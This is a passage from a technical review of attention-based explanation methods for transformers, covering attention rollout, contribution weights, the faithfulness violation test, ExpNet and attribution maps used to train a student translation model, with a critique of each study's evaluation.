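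### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which adds up paths through the layers much as Lei and colleagues later did for sparse attention. It averages the heads of each layer into one grid of weights $A^{(l)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which again stands for the bypass around attention, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}.$$

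Each row of $R$ divides the credit for one final vector among the input tokens. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows how to calculate this credit by multiplying the weights along each path. Suppose the last token gives "large" a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and "large" gives "opposite" a weight of 0.8 in the first. After halving, "opposite" gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 credit through this path, even if the last token never attends to it directly.

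Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and bypass. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) writes the split as $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A$, and rollout sets $\alpha$ to one half. The formula does not ensure that this value matches what a given layer does. According to *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the output matrices, normalisation and the layers between the attention steps.

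Rollout also does not depend on the label being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. If a model gives two labels similar probabilities, rollout produces the same heat map for both.

### Counting the vector as well as the weight

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a short vector adds little. *Contribution Weights*, from June 2026, turns this observation into a score. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the vector that token $j$ supplies, after the head's output matrix, and let $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ be the head's output at position $i$. The contribution of token $j$ is

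$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output's length, and how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Like attention weights, the contributions sum to one, but they can be negative. In the example below, the output is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

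| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Length | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.20 | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The first token gets four times as much attention as the second but contributes less than a third as much. If the first token's vector were (−0.5, 0), it would partly cancel the second token's, and the contributions would be −0.8 and 1.8. For a layer with several heads, the researchers use the layer's combined output as $o_i$, so they can also compare heads.

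Real models show the same gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, the first token of a text received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. Among the other tokens, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions. Adding the vector's length raised this to 58%, while adding its direction instead raised it to 83%. Earlier corrections that multiplied attention by length therefore left out direction, the more informative factor.

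To test whether contributions identify the tokens that matter, the researchers ran four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked the tokens in every head by average score, removed the highest-ranked ones by setting their vectors to zero in each layer, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens.

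For every model and removal rate, removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did more damage than removing those with the highest raw attention, and removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights did less damage than removing those with the lowest raw attention. Results for attention multiplied by length fell in between. The study presents these results as curves and gives no single figure for the size of the difference.

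The main test excluded "sink" tokens, the first token and others like it, which attract much attention but carry little meaning. When the researchers included these tokens, removing those ranked highest by raw attention made the models collapse immediately. The researchers take this as a sign that raw attention wrongly ranks structural tokens as important. But under the test's rule, more damage means a better ranking, so raw attention would have done very well. The models evidently need these tokens. Perplexity also rose steadily when the researchers shrank only the first token's vector in Llama. The GSM8K result is therefore good evidence about tokens that carry content, but not about all tokens.

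Contribution weights also measure how much each position contributes to the layer's output, which may not be what the prediction depends on. In the first toy example, "film" added nothing to the score for a negative label, but its contribution weight would be 0.18. Like raw attention, contribution weights apply to positions, whose vectors already mix information from several words. They account for the vectors, which rollout ignores, but they describe one layer at a time and so don't follow that mixing as rollout does.

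### Whether a word supported or opposed the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an input supports or opposes the model's prediction. This already put them at a disadvantage against gradients in Serrano and Smith's tests. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that praises the service and calls something "horrible garbage". The model labelled the review negative, but raw attention marked both the praise and the insult as supporting that label.

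Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and removes it. The change in the model's confidence in its original label $\hat y$ is

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means that the input supported the label. A violation occurs when the explanation gives the input a weight with the opposite sign to $\Delta C$. Since attention weights are positive, raw attention produces a violation whenever removing the top-weighted input makes the model more confident.

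The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and three variants, on restaurant reviews, news articles and questions about pictures. The gradient is of the output with respect to the attention weight. The results are averages over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
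| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must distinguish inputs that support a prediction from inputs that oppose it. But the third row shows that multiplying by the size of the gradient reduced violations slightly more than adding the sign did, even though the resulting score is never negative. So part of the problem is probably that attention often gives a high weight to an input with little effect, whose removal could move the confidence either way. The gradient's sign and size both help, and together they remove most of the violations.

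Other measures of faithfulness did not detect the problem. On two models that answer questions about pictures, raw attention did well on sufficiency but produced violations in about 40% of cases. Every method produced some violations, and they became more common as the researchers added layers.

These results partly answer Bastings and Filippova. Across nine explanation methods and nine datasets, attention combined with its gradient generally had fewer violations than integrated gradients or gradients multiplied by the input, two of the purpose-built methods. Part of this advantage may come from the test, since one of its three removal methods sets attention weights to zero, and the gradient with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing that weight. The combination also requires a backward pass, so it loses attention's speed advantage.

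Contribution weights do have a sign, but a negative contribution opposes the layer's output, not the predicted label. In the toy example, "a" lowered the score for a negative label, but its contribution weight would be slightly positive. The removal tests on GSM8K ranked tokens by the size of their contribution and ignored the sign.

### Learning word scores from human labels

Rollout and contribution weights use fixed formulas to turn attention into scores, whereas Mihaila's method, ExpNet, learns the conversion from examples. It leaves a trained BERT classifier unchanged and takes 24 attention weights for each word, two from each of the 12 heads in the last layer. One is the weight from the marker at the start of the text to the word, and the other is the weight from the word to the marker. A network with 417 learned parameters and one hidden layer of 16 units converts these weights into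 the probability that a person would mark the word as a reason for the label.

The training labels came from three tasks. For HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, people had marked the words. For film reviews (SST-2) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), Mihaila used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to mark the training texts, guided by 30 human-labelled examples per task. People marked the test texts.

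In each experiment, ExpNet trained on two of the tasks and then scored words for the third. This is a hard test because the reasons for calling a post hateful have little in common with those for calling a sentence ungrammatical. The table gives F1 for agreement with the human labels.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
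| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best older method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but it could mark any number of words, whereas the older methods had to mark a fixed number, which was three on SST-2. ExpNet's precision of 0.285 and recall of 0.660 on that task imply that it marked 2.3 times as many words as people did. Raw attention had a higher precision of 0.364 but found fewer of the words people had marked.

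On CoLA the fixed number was 15, and few of the sentences can have been much longer than that. Five older methods had perfect recall and a precision of about 0.215, which is what a method would get by marking every word. Their scores on this task therefore say almost nothing about how well they rank words. (Random marking scored 0.387, more than any method could get by chance if people had marked only 21.5% of the words, so Mihaila must have counted that baseline differently.)

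ExpNet's results are more modest on the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking and does not depend on how many words a method marks. ExpNet did best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

ExpNet's training on human labels can teach it which words people would choose, but doesn't reward it for finding the words that BERT used. Half of its 24 inputs have no effect on BERT's prediction. These 12 inputs are the last layer's attention weights from a word to the marker. They affect only that word's final vector, and the classifier uses only the marker's. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only these 12 weights scored 0.503, better than the full ExpNet. The weights evidently help to identify words that people consider hateful, but they cannot show why BERT called a post hateful.

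Mihaila argues that plausibility is a better standard than faithfulness for high-stakes uses, because deleting words to test faithfulness produces unnatural text, a model can compensate for the missing words, and nobody has a true explanation to compare with. These are real weaknesses, but agreement with annotators does not fix them, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge concerns a high-stakes use. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so the results do not cover BERT's mistakes, which a developer would most want to understand.

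### Testing explanations by teaching another model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared eight methods by how much their output helps another model. They used each method on a trained translation system, the teacher, to map how important each source token was for each translated token in a sentence pair. They trained a small student model from scratch on 220,000 pairs, with the maps built into its attention scores. They reasoned that a method's maps should help the student if the method captures how the teacher connects source and translation.

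The table gives the student's BLEU for translation into English when its encoder multiplied its attention scores by the maps, the most effective of four ways to combine them. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the hidden state changes direction.

| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
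| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

The researchers computed the maps from the reference translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training, so these scores measure how well the student translates with hints about the answer. A method could score well if its maps revealed a lot about the reference, whether or not they described the teacher's computation.

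A second experiment comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it tested how well the student could reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of the references. For German, BLEU rose from 54.6 without maps to 75.4 with attention and 74.2 with value zeroing, and the methods ranked much as before. However, the student still had the maps during testing.

Raw attention was less reliable with a larger teacher, mBART, whose attention went mostly to the last source token. For German, three of the four ways of using its attention maps made the student slightly worse than using no maps. With multiplication, the student scored 39.0 using attention and 51.4 using value zeroing. This fits the results on contribution weights, since value zeroing accounts for the vectors and raw attention does not.

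Some of the gap between attention and gradients comes from how Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared them. They averaged attention over all layers but took most of the gradient scores from the first layer only. When they applied one gradient method to the encoder's last layer instead, its German score rose from 33.7 to 37.7.

The effect of the maps also depended heavily on where they were used. They produced large gains only in the encoder, where source tokens attend to one another, perhaps because they gave it early information about the translation. They mostly made translation worse in the decoder's attention to the source, even though that attention, like the maps, links source tokens to translated tokens. Replacing it with the teacher's attention map lowered the score for German by 10.1 BLEU. The researchers suspect that the maps stop matching once the student chooses a different word from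 the reference.

They trained another transformer to reconstruct each method's maps from the sentence pairs. The better this transformer recovered a method's three most important source tokens for each translated token, the more that method had helped the student (correlations between 0.88 and 0.97). Attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct, so attention may rank highly partly because the student is also a transformer. A student with a different design might benefit more from other maps.
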